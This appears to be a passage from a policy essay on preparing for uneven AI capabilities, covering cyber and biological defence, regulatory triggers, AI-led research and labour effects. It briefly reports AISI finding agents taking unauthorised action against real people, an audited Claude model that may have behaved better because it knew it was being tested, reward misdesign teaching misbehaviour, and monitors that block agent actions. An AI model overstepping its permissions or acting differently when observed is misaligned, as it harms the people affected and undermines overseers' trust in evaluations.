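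Defenders can fix some flaws sooner than others. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A tool that could predict which 200 attackers would use next would be more useful than one that found another thousand. But the list is a poor basis for predicting future attacks, because it includes only flaws used in attacks that someone noticed, and AI is making the other 94,800 easier to exploit.

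### Tools for the steps that lag

The evidence favors building AI tools for the slower steps after a software flaw is found, rather than more tools for finding flaws, which the market already supplies. AI tools could merge duplicate reports, test whether a fix breaks anything, and install it on thousands of machines with a way to undo it. Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion effort to validate and distribute fixes for open-source software, and the security company Chainguard has offered to act as a maintainer of last resort.

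Other defences, such as requiring a second proof of identity, isolating important systems and watching for intruders, limit the damage even from flaws that nobody has found yet. Haigh believes attacks like those in AISI's test would be detectable, though detection helps only if someone reacts in time. Since Zero Energy had no security team, nobody has shown how well a good one would do against these models. That makes automated detection and response a promising area, and a fairly cheap experiment could answer many of the open questions about it.

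Adoption may still be the main delay. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the tools and standards that could protect the country already exist, but using them has become more urgent. He wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours. The main obstacles to going from 40 days to a few hours are permissions, old equipment and fear of breaking something. A better model helps reduce that fear if it can test fixes well. Toner expects a large advantage for organisations that can change their processes to fit AI. These are often new organisations, while power companies and hospitals are usually old.

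Government programmes can be slow too. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Cyber Shield, a plan for automated national cyberdefence that will take five years. If the NCSC is right about open-weight models, attackers will be able to break into networks like Zero Energy early in that period. The plan may still be worthwhile, but the parts it can deliver in its first year deserve priority.

The tools themselves also carry risk. A program that can install software on every machine in a hospital is very useful to an attacker who takes control of it, and the AI inside it may misbehave even without one. During a routine security test in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Builders should limit what each agent can change and make sure a person can reverse those changes.

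### Biological defence

Vaccines take much longer to deploy than software fixes, which can reach a million computers in a day. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators authorised it only in December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week. Manufacturing and delivering the doses took many more months, and unlike a faulty software update, a faulty vaccine can't be withdrawn from someone who has had it.

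AI can probably help sooner with the parts of biological defence that consist of processing information. Forethought suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, spotting outbreaks early, and giving people personal advice about their exposure to infection. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, spotting an outbreak 15 days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases. But someone still has to collect the samples that provide the data. Screening is also limited because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't check.

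Developers can also try to delay the harmful ability, for example by removing dangerous material from the data used to train open-weight protein models. AISI reported in October 2026 that this is effective and leaves other abilities largely intact, but that someone determined may be able to undo it with further training. The delay is still useful, but planners shouldn't rely on it lasting for a particular length of time.

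Work on the physical parts of biodefense needs to start much earlier than work on the software. If a dangerous ability is three years away and a vaccine factory takes four years to build and approve, a factory started today will be ready a year too late, however good AI becomes at designing vaccines. Planners therefore have to act on weaker forecasts than they would accept in cybersecurity. Spare manufacturing capacity, stocks of protective equipment and cleaner indoor air also help against natural outbreaks, so they are useful even if the forecasts are wrong. A team with a small budget could still start with screening or early detection, where software can make a difference within months.

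### Ranking candidate tools

To compare projects, a planner needs to know how much sooner the team's work would deliver each tool, how many of the people who need it would be using it in time, and how much of the harm it would prevent. Multiplying the three gives a rough score. The figures below are illustrative and concern attacks on small organisations.

| Candidate | Months gained | Share reached in time | Share of harm prevented | Score |
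|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another flaw-finder | 1 | 70% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Automatic testing and installation of fixes | 8 | 25% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Automatic detection of intruders | 6 | 30% | 35% | 0.63 |

The inputs are too rough for the difference between the last two to mean anything. The flaw-finder's low score is more robust, because both of the other tools would still score higher if they gained only one month.

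The score leaves out three considerations. The first is who else would benefit from the tool. One that finds flaws also helps attackers, whereas one that installs fixes mostly helps owners, so the flaw-finding tool should rank lower still. The second is whether the tool would be useful even if the forecast is wrong, as most good security and public health measures would be. The third is how early work has to start, because a slow physical project may need funding before a more valuable software project does.

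Teams should assess tools for judgement and coordination separately, because these tools could slightly reduce many kinds of harm, but only if someone acts on their output. Before building one, a team should find a specific ministry, company or treaty body that has agreed to try it, and identify which decision the tool might change.

Each project should also set a date for comparing its tool with the newest general model used on its own. If the general model does as well, the team should stop improving the tool and keep the parts that don't depend on any model, such as data, tests, agreements with users, and permission to install fixes.

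## Designing policy for uneven capabilities

Lawmakers have to write rules for models that don't exist yet, so each rule needs a trigger, a condition that decides which models or companies it covers. Uneven capabilities cause problems for all four main types of trigger.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know | A dangerous system escapes if | The rule applies needlessly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Better algorithms made it cheap to train | A very large model turns out to be weak |
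| General capability score | Mostly after training | It excels in one harmful field and is mediocre elsewhere | It is good at nearly everything except what could do harm |
| Dangerous ability in one field | After testing | Nobody thought to test for that ability | It passes exams but lacks a practical skill that the harm requires |
| Observed harm | After the event | The first harm is irreversible, or nobody notices it | A harmless blunder gets a lot of attention |

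### Training compute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can predict it before training starts and because it was a fair guide to capability for years.

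Training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that rules relying on this threshold alone did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

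backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a secret project might not need one. But "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same thread that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶, so the law could still cover the most capable ones.

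A compute threshold can also cover the wrong model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains how new training techniques probably let OpenAI make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search with less training compute. Any threshold between the amounts used for the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, this tenfold reduction would offset about two years of those gains.

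### One score for general capability

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Companies would promise not to train models below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

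The main advantage of tracking loss is early warning. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, and a drop may indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

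| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was stronger. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal, and Kaplan raises two more objections. A company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for instance by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

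Kaplan's evidence for the last point is at most suggestive. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed.

The proposal is also unfinished. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit or date, and Microsoft's AI chief doesn't think different companies' scores are directly comparable.

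An index measured after training would include the gains from reinforcement learning, but it could still miss a model that is much stronger in one field than in the others. Suppose a rule applies to any model that averages at least 70 across ten fields. A model that scores 100 for attacking networks and 60 in each of the other nine fields averages 64, so the rule doesn't cover it. The rule would cover a model that scores only 25 for attacking networks but 75 in every other field, because its average is 70.

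### Dangerous abilities and observed harm

Company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities in particular fields. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" threshold for biology at giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Such thresholds suit uneven systems better than an average score across fields does, because one strong ability is enough to cross them. But testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack may miss a model that can supply the one step a group lacks.

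A threshold can also be unclear about what it applies to. When Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its threshold for AI research, it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. A law with a similar threshold would have to specify whether it applies to individual models or to a company's research.

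Observed harm is the only trigger that doesn't require anyone to predict what a model can do. SB 53 uses it alongside compute, requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Deciding which incidents should count is hard. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents. A duty to report every blocked decision would have produced over 21,000 reports, most of them probably trivial.

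The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing incidents and near misses. It recommends quick containment for frequent harms, monitoring for slow ones, and tests before deployment for harms that would be hard to reverse. By the same logic, rules about fraud or jobs can reasonably wait for observed harm, but rules about pandemics should not.

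### Tracking the floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose tracking a model's general floor, the baseline of ability it reaches across skills, together with the spikes that rise above it. Planning a biological attack takes reasoning and field knowledge in addition to any single skill, so a spike should be more dangerous in a model with a high floor. Morris and colleagues also expect a rising floor to make new spikes more likely. They offer this as a way to monitor models, not as a legal threshold, and say researchers still need to test how such measures relate to real risks.

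A regulator could turn the idea into a rule like this:

| | No dangerous spike | Dangerous spike |
|---|---|---|
| Low floor | Routine reports | Restrict access to that ability |
| High floor | Test more fields, more often | Require full safeguards before the company uses the model internally |

A model's floor, the level of its weakest abilities, is difficult to define. If it includes reading clocks, a model that can plan a long attack could count as having a low floor. It would be better to measure only the general abilities that a long project needs, such as planning, memory and recovering from mistakes. A low floor also offers less protection when skilled people can do what the model can't.

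Kaplan similarly proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index measured after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes it harder for a system to escape them all, but it also gives companies more to argue about. The rule has to specify in advance what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

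### Reporting on automated AI research

If AI becomes especially good at AI research, it could soon improve sharply at other tasks too, so outsiders need to know how much of that research is automated. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a basic disagreement between observers who expect fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration, and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Regular reports on the extent of automation would help settle this, and both sides could support them.

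In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based safety rules. These would include incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The rules would in effect require companies to report on automated research, but Lehane doesn't say which figures they would have to provide.

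Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for that work went to safety.

These figures need outside checks, because the company decides what "led" means and which week to publish. A share of work also doesn't measure how much faster a project gets done. Amdahl's law implies that the parts that still depend on people limit the speedup, so a useful report would also include how much of the project's time they take.

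Policy should also cover unreleased models. By Kaplan's figures, Anthropic had an internal model in September that scored 181.8 on the company's capability index. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 179.4, while the company's best internal model that month scored 186.3. A rule that applied only after public release would have taken effect more than five weeks after Anthropic had a stronger model.

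### What each company gains

The companies know the most about these measures, but they also have a lot to gain from which ones are chosen. A limit on pretraining loss would leave OpenAI free to keep improving its reasoning models through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen steeply in 2026, so the limit might soon restrict it too. National rules could also spare OpenAI from many different state laws, although Lehane supports several of those laws until Congress acts.

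Anthropic would benefit from a capability index in a similar way, since the index would count gains from reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's, that a loss limit would miss. A cap on pretraining, which Anthropic argues against, would also restrict its own largest models. But McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the threshold proposal more credible than one that would place no burden on Anthropic.

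The proposed waiting period is harder to judge. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The pause exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. A wait that applied equally to everyone could also help the leading company stay ahead.

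Amodei's other principles would limit this discretion. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), they include risk assessments before training and internal use, independent evaluators inside each company, and a regulator that can block a release. Google has less at stake in the floor-and-spikes proposal, which creates no obligations and, Morris and colleagues say, is not company policy.

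The proposals may still be right, but this is a reason for regulators to have outsiders do the measuring and to ask each company which of its own recent models its preferred rule would have stopped.

### Which jobs change first

If the causes of uneven progress are a good guide, AI should affect programming, data analysis and similar work first, because these tasks are digital and often easy to check. Office jobs that involve moving between many programs should be next, since AI's ability to use a computer trails its ability to write software by about a year and a half. Nursing and repair work should come later because much of it is physical.

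Workers exposed to AI early won't necessarily lose their jobs. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may complement workers, who remain valuable wherever the AI is weak, while smoother systems may have little effect until they suddenly replace people. Suppose a job has ten tasks and the employer needs a score of 80 on each. A smooth system that scores 75 on every task can't do any of them well enough, but a ten-point improvement lets it do all ten. A jagged system with scores spaced evenly from 35 to 125 can already do five, and the same improvement adds only one more.

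This is a hypothesis, and an uneven system could still replace people in one occupation if its strengths happened to match that occupation's tasks. Employers may also need fewer people even when every job keeps some human tasks.

The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is mostly complementing workers so far. In August, Claude contributed to more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research but led only about a quarter of it. The World Internet Conference says that effects on employment are accumulating gradually, while fraud and other misuse already cause tangible harm. Neither source counts jobs, and Anthropic is not a typical employer.

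AI may affect freelancers sooner than employees, because someone who sells finished projects has fewer other duties to fall back on when AI can do the project. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of freelance projects. Beginners are also at risk, because a company can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. Governments should watch freelance orders and entry-level hiring, which may fall well before unemployment rises.

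### Adaptation time

Adaptation time is the time between when a system first gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. Governments often have only part of that time to prepare. Suppose a company's internal model gains a dangerous ability in month 0, the company releases the model in month 3, and a freely downloadable rival matches it in month 9. The adaptation time is nine months, but a government that learns of the ability at release has only six. If it needs eight months to protect its systems, it will finish in month 11, two months late. If the company reported the ability to the government confidentially in month 0, the government could finish in month 8.

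Holding models back can lengthen the adaptation period, perhaps by more than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, for instance by learning from American models. If US companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might barely change. These estimates are for AI in general, so the gap for one dangerous ability could be much shorter. If the model were stolen, the adaptation period could end immediately.

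During that time, governments can give trusted defenders early access, test the model against their own systems, and warn banks and power companies about specific weaknesses. They can also release emergency money if they have already agreed who gets it. Slower measures, such as training inspectors, have to start before the ability exists. Lehane borrows the phrase "defenders window" from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and argues that lawmakers face a similar closing window. Lawmakers could use it to pass a law now whose strictest parts take effect only when a stated condition is met.

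### Choosing policies when the order is uncertain

A government can start by listing the orders in which abilities might plausibly arrive. AI can already break into well-defended test networks, so faster security fixes are worthwhile whatever comes next. Suppose there are three possibilities for the next major change:

- *Research first:* AI takes over most AI research.
- *Biology first:* AI removes the hardest step in making a dangerous pathogen.
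- *Office work first:* AI becomes reliable enough to replace many office workers.

The next step is to judge how much each measure would help or hurt under each order. The scores below are illustrative and take drawbacks into account.

| Measure | Research first | Biology first | Office work first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on internal models and automated research | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders | +1 | +3 | +1 |
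| A 60-to-90-day wait before new models do capabilities research | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs | −1 | −1 | +3 |

Reports and DNA screening help under every order, so the government should adopt them now. Screening would be useful even without AI, and California's legislature has already passed a bill, AB 1864, that would require it. The other two measures each help under only one order. If p is the probability of research coming first, the waiting period is worth having when

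3p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 40%. Wage insurance has a smaller downside, so it needs only a 25% chance that office work comes first.

Each of these measures then needs a warning sign that would show the risk it addresses is likely enough to justify acting, and an independent party to confirm that sign. For the waiting period, the sign could be a finding by evaluators that AI leads half of the research at a major developer. For wage insurance, it could be two consecutive quarters in which entry-level hiring falls much faster in exposed occupations than in others. Both measures should end if the evidence reverses.

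The first sign may appear soon. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising as fast as it did up to August, it will reach 50% in early 2027, which leaves too little time to draft and pass a law after the sign appears. Legislators should therefore pass the waiting-period law in advance and have it take effect only when the sign appears. Similarly, a system to identify and pay recipients of wage insurance needs to be in place before anyone claims it.

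The procedure can fail if capabilities arrive in an order that isn't on the list. Before choosing its measures, a government should ask critics to propose a fourth order and check whether the first two measures still help. For example, if strong AI research quickly led to both dangerous biology and automated office work, all four measures could be needed within months, and the slowest to set up would have to start first.
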